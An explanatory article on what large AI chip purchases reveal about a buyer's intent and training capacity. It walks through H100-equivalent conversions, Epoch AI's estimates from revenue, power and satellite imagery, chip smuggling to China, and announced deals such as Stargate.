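# GPU purchases as evidence of AI ambitions and frontier training capacity

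## What does someone infer from a large GPU purchase?

In April 2023, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, a source told Business Insider that the purchase showed Musk was "committed", since Twitter had little other reason to spend so much on GPUs.

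Journalists, investors, rival companies and governments often conclude from a large GPU purchase that the buyer means to build a leading AI model, or they use the purchase to calculate how large a model the buyer could now build. Either conclusion can be right, but the two need different evidence, and a purchase can support one without settling the other.

### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Many of those multiplications don't depend on each other's results, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives this as the reason AI chips far outperform ordinary processors at such work. Nvidia, the largest maker, calls its AI chips GPUs because engineers first developed the design for computer graphics,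 a history that Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) mentions. Google's AI chips are called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium.

Companies use these chips for training and inference. During training, software runs through an enormous collection of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes pre-training, the first stage of training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Many AI chips can be used for both training and inference, which is one reason a purchase alone doesn't show what the buyer plans to do.

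The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI computing, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers quote speeds. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

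Developers need many chips to finish the largest training runs in a practical amount of time. The largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists a theoretical top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, the chip the industry commonly uses for comparison. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 100,000 of them, dividing the work perfectly, would need about 12 days. Real clusters are much less efficient, so real runs take longer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run up to then.

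People care about these totals because, with good methods, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. Post-training (further training that refines the model) and letting models calculate for longer when people use them also take chips, and the report says more of the gains have come from these two methods since early 2025.

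### Comparing unlike chips

A report of "10,000 GPUs" means little until one knows which GPUs. Analysts deal with this by converting a fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match its speed on paper. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

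On this measure, 10,000 chips of one type can have nearly thirty times the computing power of 10,000 of another. The A100, the H100's predecessor, reaches 312 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so 10,000 A100s equal only about 3,200 H100e. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them equal 23,000 H100e. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Nvidia's newest hardware, Rubin, at up to 17,500 trillion, so 10,000 Rubin chips would equal about 88,000 H100e.

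The "8-bit" in the definition refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that developers have been moving towards them. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point formats with the H100's generation and 4-bit formats with the next, Blackwell. Part of the growth in advertised chip speeds therefore comes from shorter numbers.

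Some sources compare chips at 8-bit precision and others at 16-bit, and the choice can change the answer, so it should be checked before comparing two published fleets. A chip that matches the H100 at 16-bit but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100 in a 16-bit comparison. It counts as half of one under Epoch's rule, which compares the chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 large systems, reports performance mostly at 16-bit but calculates H100-equivalents from the 8-bit figure. Its totals for March 2025 are 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for the United States (apparently at 16-bit) and 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> for China, a ratio of just under five to one. In H100-equivalents, the same machines total 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The gap is presumably wider because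 more of the Chinese systems run on chips that gain nothing from 8-bit formats.

Sometimes it is unclear what a reported figure counts. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" Nvidia "NVLink72" systems. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that such a rack holds 72 GPUs, so a reader could take him to mean 100,000 chips or 7.2 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already given the figure as more than 100,000 GPUs in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. That settles this case, but most buyers don't give interviews that clarify their figures.

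### Intent and capacity

Someone may infer from a large GPU purchase that the buyer wants to build a leading model (intent) or that it could train a model of a certain size (capacity).

Business Insider's source inferred Twitter's intent by elimination, since the company had no other obvious use for its GPUs. The strength of such an inference depends on what else the buyer might do with the chips. Safe Superintelligence, the lab of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a very clear case because it has no product, and so no customers whose requests might be using up its chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports the lab's statement that an investment by Nvidia will let it expand its compute tenfold within 12 months. Research and training are the only likely uses of that compute.

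AM Intelligence, an Indian company, is the opposite case. Mint's *Greenko founders-backed AM Intelligence orders 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in $4 billion deal* reports that it placed a binding order for 20,000 Rubin GPUs at around $4 billion. By the 8-bit figures above, that is roughly 177,000 H100e, nearly as large as the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, which had 200,000 H100s and similar chips. But the company plans to rent its chips out. Its target customers include frontier labs (developers working at or near the most capable level of the day), so the chips may yet help to train another company's leading model.

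A company can also have large computing capacity while buying few chips. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and chip deals through 2045. An observer who counted only chips bought outright would miss most of the capacity these two leading developers use, and would attribute much of it to the cloud companies.

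### From order to model

An estimate of capacity depends on whether the chips are ordered, delivered, installed, connected in a cluster, allocated to model development, and used in a final training run that produces a capable model. A conclusion about intent depends on far fewer of these steps. An order may be enough if it is firm and expensive and the buyer has no better use for the chips than developing models.

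An order leads to a delivery only if the contract is binding, the buyer can raise the money and the chipmaker has the supply. The delivered chips then need servers, a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI explains that chipmakers record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Sales figures therefore include chips that are not yet in use, and getting a cluster running after delivery can take further weeks or months.

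Installed chips must also form a cluster, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. Chips that share a training run exchange intermediate results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them waiting. A company with 100,000 H100s spread over twenty sites has the same H100e total as a company with 100,000 at one site, but would find it much harder to train a single large model. The job is difficult even at one site. Brockman told Stratechery that harnessing so many GPUs was "a real engineering challenge".

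The owner then has to give the cluster to model development. Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind (its AI lab), its cloud customers and other internal uses. Meta and Google run large AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI considers it "quite unclear" whether cloud rental, internal AI labs or product features take the most compute at the biggest data-center owners, so a newspaper reader who sees only a purchase total is unlikely to know.

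Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, researchers need chips for experiments, for generating data and for models that are never released. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned supercomputers with the largest known training runs between 2019 and 2025, assuming that the runs achieved 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the runs required. Someone who assumed that the largest cluster at the time would be used for just one model for the length of a training run would have overestimated the size of that model about tenfold.

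The last step, from a large training run to a capable model, takes good data, sound methods, people who know how to use them, and time. According to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), Microsoft had its first racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips running in October 2024. OpenAI released its first model trained partly on GB200s in December 2025 and its first trained fully on them in February 2026. Those intervals of 14 and 16 months don't include the time needed to order, deliver and install the chips.

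Losses along the chain multiply. If 80% of the chips make it through each of five steps, about a third remain at the end, so an analyst who ignores the 20% loss at each step will overestimate the final number by a factor of about three.

### Who relies on these inferences

Pilz and colleagues write that governments use chip counts to judge how their countries compare in AI, and that estimates of the power those chips draw can help with planning electricity grids. They also describe compute as a possible tool of governance, since a state that wants to influence AI development can try to control who gets the chips. For that purpose, capacity matters more than anyone's stated plans. Epoch AI tracks the largest developers' compute because it considers the growth of training runs, and of research computing generally, crucial to AI progress. Forecasters use such counts to estimate what models will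 be able to do in a few years.

According to Muppidi and Huang, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its ability to stay at the frontier was "substantially dependent" on securing enough compute. Anyone buying its shares is therefore betting partly that its computing contracts will become working clusters. Suppliers also gain when people take GPU purchases as evidence of AI ambitions. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, celebrated Astra, he promised that 400,000 more GPUs were coming. The Next Web described those GPUs as revenue Nvidia had not yet booked.

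Some analysts skip most of the steps between hardware and training runs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states, uses growth in hardware purchases to approximate growth in training requirements. It also estimates that data centers drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, a thirtyfold range. Even a run at the low end would require the owner to dedicate enough of the site to training one model for long enough.

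## How do outsiders work out who has how many AI chips?

Few buyers publish how many AI chips they have. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of chip owners mentions Meta as an exception. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy about 340,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its close relatives) that year, but it did not later confirm whether it had.

Analysts estimate most chip holdings indirectly, from chipmakers' revenue, the electricity a company's computers can draw, or satellite images and paperwork about its data centers. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on chip sales, chip owners and data centers.

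### From revenue to chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and, as a listed company, reports its revenue every quarter. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, its data-center division took in $115.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset explains how to turn such a figure into a number of chips.

The first step is to remove revenue that did not come from chips. Nvidia reports networking equipment separately, which leaves $102.3 billion of "compute" revenue for that year. Epoch takes off another 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It then divides the remainder among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say when they present results. In 2023 and 2024 about 80% came from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Finally, Epoch divides each model's revenue by its average price. For the H100 and H200 in 2024 it uses a range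 of $25,000 to $32,000, with a midpoint of about $28,200. A rough version of the whole calculation is:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

Epoch's full model works quarter by quarter and gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

The price is the least certain number here. The press and analysts reported H100 prices from $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year and on whether the price was for a bare chip or a share of a complete server. If the average price were $20,000, the same revenue would mean nearly 4 million chips.

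Nvidia's Jensen Huang later provided figures for checking the method, saying that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces, so Epoch takes his second figure to mean 3 million GPUs. Using its model, Epoch had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low, which is good for an outside estimate. Epoch suggests it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high.

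There is less public evidence about chips other than Nvidia's. Google designs its TPUs but buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then divides it by an estimated price per chip, which is the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon's Trainium, Epoch relies mainly on one total that Amazon disclosed. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium.

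### Dividing the chips among buyers

A total for Nvidia doesn't show who bought the chips, but the company does tell investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. The share is usually around half. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the top five customers accounted for slightly over 50%. Epoch takes these to be the hyperscalers, the largest data-center owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

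Financial and industry analysts have tried to divide that half by company. In late 2024 the research firm Omdia published the best-known counts of the Nvidia AI chips each company bought that year. The table shows those counts, the share of Nvidia's total revenue that Epoch derives from them, and the shares that Bloomberg's analysts estimated separately.

| Company | Omdia's count for 2024 | Share of Nvidia's revenue, from Omdia's counts | Share of Nvidia's revenue, Bloomberg |
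|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | no estimate |

Omdia's ratios between companies are more useful than its chip counts. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below its own, possibly because Omdia covered only part of the year. Omdia's number for Meta is also a third lower than the 340,000 chips Meta had planned to buy. Epoch therefore keeps the proportions between the five companies but rescales the counts so that together they account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue. The result agrees closely with Bloomberg's.

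By 2025 these estimates were out of date, and Epoch used capital spending to adjust them. Listed companies report how much they invest in buildings and equipment, but not how much of that goes on AI chips. Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue from 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a falling portion of Meta's investment even as that investment grew quickly, presumably because of AI, and Epoch found this implausible. The same check is less informative for Amazon, which also invests in warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on data centers for its own chips.

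One more correction is for bulk discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, which is small compared with the uncertainty about prices.

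The same arithmetic can test news reports. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or $100,000 per chip, for a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Racks of these chips, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, so either the money covers more than the chips or the order was larger than reported. Dividing $40 billion by the usual price would have given an estimate of at least 800,000 chips.

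### From electricity to chips

Sales data are little help with companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. But OpenAI has disclosed the peak power draw of its computing equipment, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Power capacity is a good guide to how many chips a company has, as disclosures by the cloud company CoreWeave show. It told US regulators that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It had added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Almost all of the new chips were H100s or H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The rest powers other processors, memory, fans and network equipment. Epoch's estimate, based on the specifications of Nvidia's servers, is almost the same, at 1,454 watts per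 chip.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this reasoning to OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch allows for rounding, possible errors in the figure, and a 10% chance that it includes cooling and electrical losses as well as the computers. Its central estimate of OpenAI's IT power (the peak draw of the computing equipment alone) is then 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

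Epoch then has to guess which chips use that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, on contracts that last several years. Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. The mix makes a large difference because newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200 GPUs, but each GB200 GPU is worth 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of them provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would come to 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.4 million if every one were a GB200.

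With its estimated mix, Epoch arrives at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and losses, the estimate would be just over a million. Epoch considers that surprisingly low, which is one reason it reads the power figure as IT power.

Epoch checked the result against what OpenAI reportedly spends on cloud computing. The formula for this is:

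H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch's documentation shows the full calculation of Anthropic's chip count at the end of 2024, when no power figure was available. Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, which pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at $1.95 an hour each. The same method gives 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), starting from $16.3 billion of spending that year. This is within 6% of the estimate from power.

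The two estimates agree less closely a year earlier. For the end of 2024, spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Epoch trusts the power figure more because it describes the fleet on a particular day. A year's spending has to be converted into a rate for the last day of the year, and for a company growing this fast, the result depends on when in the year the growth came.

The only figure for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that Amazon's and Google's chips cost it less to rent than Nvidia's. Epoch still estimates that Anthropic had more than a million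 H100e, partly because one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, already held about 470,000.

### From satellite images to chips

That Indiana figure comes from studying the site itself. Satellites can't see chips inside a building, but the chips produce a lot of heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data-center dataset, its researchers first locate a site through news, company announcements, permits or a search of satellite images. They recognise an AI data center by its fans and cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, whereas a warehouse of the same size would mostly have trucks and loading bays.

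They then count and measure the cooling units. Using specifications for hundreds of commercial products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power follows from a short formula:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gave the amount of water the towers could circulate, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

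Omaha was an unusually good match. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double Epoch's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, but it had already used those comparisons to tune the model. It is probably safer to use Epoch's broader error range, in which an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site estimated at 100 megawatts would then usually have between about 70 and 140.

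Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Paperwork helps catch such errors. US data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how powerful they are. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is less consistently true of the largest sites. Sometimes a builder or owner states the power or the number of chips. Epoch had six sources for the Abilene site, which put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

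Permits and announcements, however, describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, and found inconsistencies. It also reports an objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Images are good evidence of when a building went up and fair evidence of its power, but the objection is strongest for the chips, because an analyst can't get from power to chips without knowing what is in the racks.

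When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it uses its data on chip ownership to assume they are the ones the owner was probably buying about three months earlier. It also used Nvidia's sales mix to estimate OpenAI's chips from its power. If the sales data are wrong about the mix, the estimates from power and from satellite images will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

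The site method also covers only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an initial dataset of 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the dataset covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### Who has the most

Sales data remain the best source for ranking owners. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total.

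Nvidia's sales alone don't reveal Google's lead. Google bought about a third as many Nvidia chips as Microsoft in 2024, according to Omdia. But almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are TPUs, which it has mostly kept for itself and its cloud customers. News about large "GPU purchases" leaves these chips out.

Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e in its two large Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, around a ninth of Google's total. CoreWeave, a far less famous company that rents out its chips, owned about 850,000. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers. The Chinese figure is the least certain of these, partly because Epoch leaves some compute out of it and partly because Chinese data centers are harder to study.

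### Huawei's site at Horinger

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own estimates, so it has a commercial reason to stress the confusion. But the spread is easy to believe, because China's largest data-center customer files no annual report with US regulators, several of the biggest data-center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the original documents are in Chinese.

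Outsiders can still estimate a data center's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses purchased high-resolution images of a three-zone campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. The buildings look nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have too few cooling towers for racks of powerful AI chips. Leaving that zone out, the study found four complete buildings with cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

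Satellite images also gave clues about whether the buildings were running. In one image, water vapor hung over a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the buildings showed signs of operating by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers its estimate of their power to 170 megawatts because companies have reportedly filled only about 76% of the racks in the area.

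To convert this into chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the Huawei chips on sale about four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, they count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100. Their total is 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's larger Memphis site and the biggest AI data center in the world.

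The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. For OpenAI, which disclosed its power and mostly uses well-documented chips, the top was less than twice the bottom. The power estimate seems sound. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study, Epoch compared its estimate of 286 megawatts with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). Cottier and Bye also checked that Huawei had made enough chips. By August the campus would have needed about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

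Horinger would be a large cluster even at the bottom of the interval, and it would be far smaller than Colossus 2 even at the top. But the comparison depends on knowing that the chips are Huawei's. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, while Epoch's estimate for OpenAI works out at about 890. An analyst who assumed the buildings held Nvidia chips would have reported about 150,000 H100e. That mistake is unlikely at Huawei's own campus, but the owners of other Chinese sites may well have Nvidia chips, including some they were not supposed to get.

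### Chips that the counts miss or misplace

Nvidia's filings give its largest direct customers' shares of revenue but don't name them, and many of these customers only assemble servers for other companies. In Nvidia's most recent fiscal year, about a fifth of its revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from those customers was for end users in the United States and Europe, so counting chips by the direct customer's headquarters would wrongly assign many American users' chips to Taiwan. Nvidia's figures for end users are better, but it estimates them from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, who hold about a quarter of the AI compute on Nvidia chips.

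Renting also distorts comparisons between countries, since a Chinese company can train models on chips it rents in Malaysia or the United States. Oracle, for instance, rents AI chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from data centers reportedly outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. It puts China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign clouds. A count of chips inside China would leave out more than a fifth of that total.

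Smuggled chips are also hidden from outsiders. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some are smuggled in. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), an announcement from a Washington security think tank, puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the upper end would be more than half. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having entered through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

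Smuggling hardly affects estimates of the world total, since Nvidia still records the sale. It does affect estimates of each country's share, because smuggled chips are still attributed to a buyer in another country. Epoch's figure of just over 5% for China excludes both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Adding the central smuggling estimate would raise China's share to about 8%. The two figures count different chips, so a comparison between countries should state which one it uses.

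Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would be part of the remedy. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues for such a "Know Your Customer" scheme because the US government can't otherwise know how China uses its compute or how companies get around existing rules.

### When owners had to report

For a short time, the US government planned to get the numbers directly from the owners. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require companies, individuals and other organizations to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and computing power.

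The order set a threshold to apply until the department wrote a more detailed definition. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. Reaching the threshold takes about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision and twice as many at 16-bit.

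Even if the 10,000 or so GPUs that Musk reportedly bought for Twitter in 2023 were all H100s, they would have reached at most a fifth of the threshold. The threshold also applied only to a single data center, so an American owner of a campus the size of Horinger might have argued that each building was a separate data center. Horinger's 81,000 H100e are comfortably above the threshold at 8-bit, but by Epoch's estimates none of its three working buildings exceeds it alone.

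In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No US rule in force in late 2026 appears to impose the same general duty on people who acquire a large cluster. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, but a company that buys 100,000 chips and rents them all out has no model of its own to report.

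## When does an announced purchase become working computing power?

Sales figures and satellite images mostly show chips that a maker has already sold. News stories often cover purchases that nobody has paid for yet, of chips the maker may not have built. The strength of such a story as evidence depends largely on what the buyer would lose by canceling.

### From ambition to powered cluster

A stated ambition commits a buyer the least, because a company that misses its target may be embarrassed but doesn't owe anyone money. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers for OpenAI over four years. Meta's chip target for 2024 was another stated ambition.

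A letter of intent goes a little further by recording the main terms of a deal that two companies hope to make, usually without obliging either to complete it. Nvidia and OpenAI signed one in September 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2025), Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and the companies would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

A reserved order is an agreement for chips that the maker will deliver later. In October 2025 OpenAI arranged to secure up to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity using chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. Kumar reports in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* that the agreement included warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for 160 million AMD shares, worth more than $26 billion. The 6 gigawatts is only a maximum. How firmly such an order binds the buyer depends on its minimum purchase and cancellation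 terms, which companies rarely publish.

Chips that have been paid for and delivered may not work yet. In early 2025, many cloud companies had received racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips but, as Epoch AI notes, reportedly couldn't put them into service for months because the racks overheated.

Only an installed and powered cluster can train a model. Amazon's campus in Indiana had reached this stage by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that it had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips in place.

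### Nvidia's letter of intent and Stargate

Ten gigawatts would have been more than five times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Ten gigawatts of GB200 systems would have contained nearly 5 million GPUs. Nvidia was to pay in ten instalments of $10 billion as OpenAI expanded.

Ten weeks after the announcement, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that talks had broken down after some people at Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang then told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). He was right about the letter, though many readers of the original headlines had probably thought the money was committed.

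Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares. Unlike the instalments planned earlier, this investment was not tied to new capacity. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Huang said in March that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public.

Anyone who had added 10 gigawatts to a forecast because of the letter would have had to remove them. But OpenAI still planned to grow, and it found ways to pay for chips other than the one described in the letter. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

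Nvidia later scaled back another promise to OpenAI. In late July 2026, news emerged that it planned to guarantee $250 billion of financing for a data center in Ohio. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that the figure had fallen below $120 billion by mid-August. The planned size of the site hadn't changed, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia урезала финансовую гарантию OpenAI вдвое* (2026). Nvidia was now guaranteeing only the first phase, due to open in 2028, and had postponed its decision on another 5 gigawatts.

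Stargate has produced working computers, though far fewer than the headline figure might suggest. In September 2026, twenty months into the four-year plan, Epoch AI knew of only one operating Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, and it was less powerful than Amazon's campus in Indiana. But OpenAI tripled its power capacity during 2025, mostly at data centers outside Stargate, so an analyst who followed only Stargate would have badly underestimated OpenAI's growth.

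### What the $3 trillion covers

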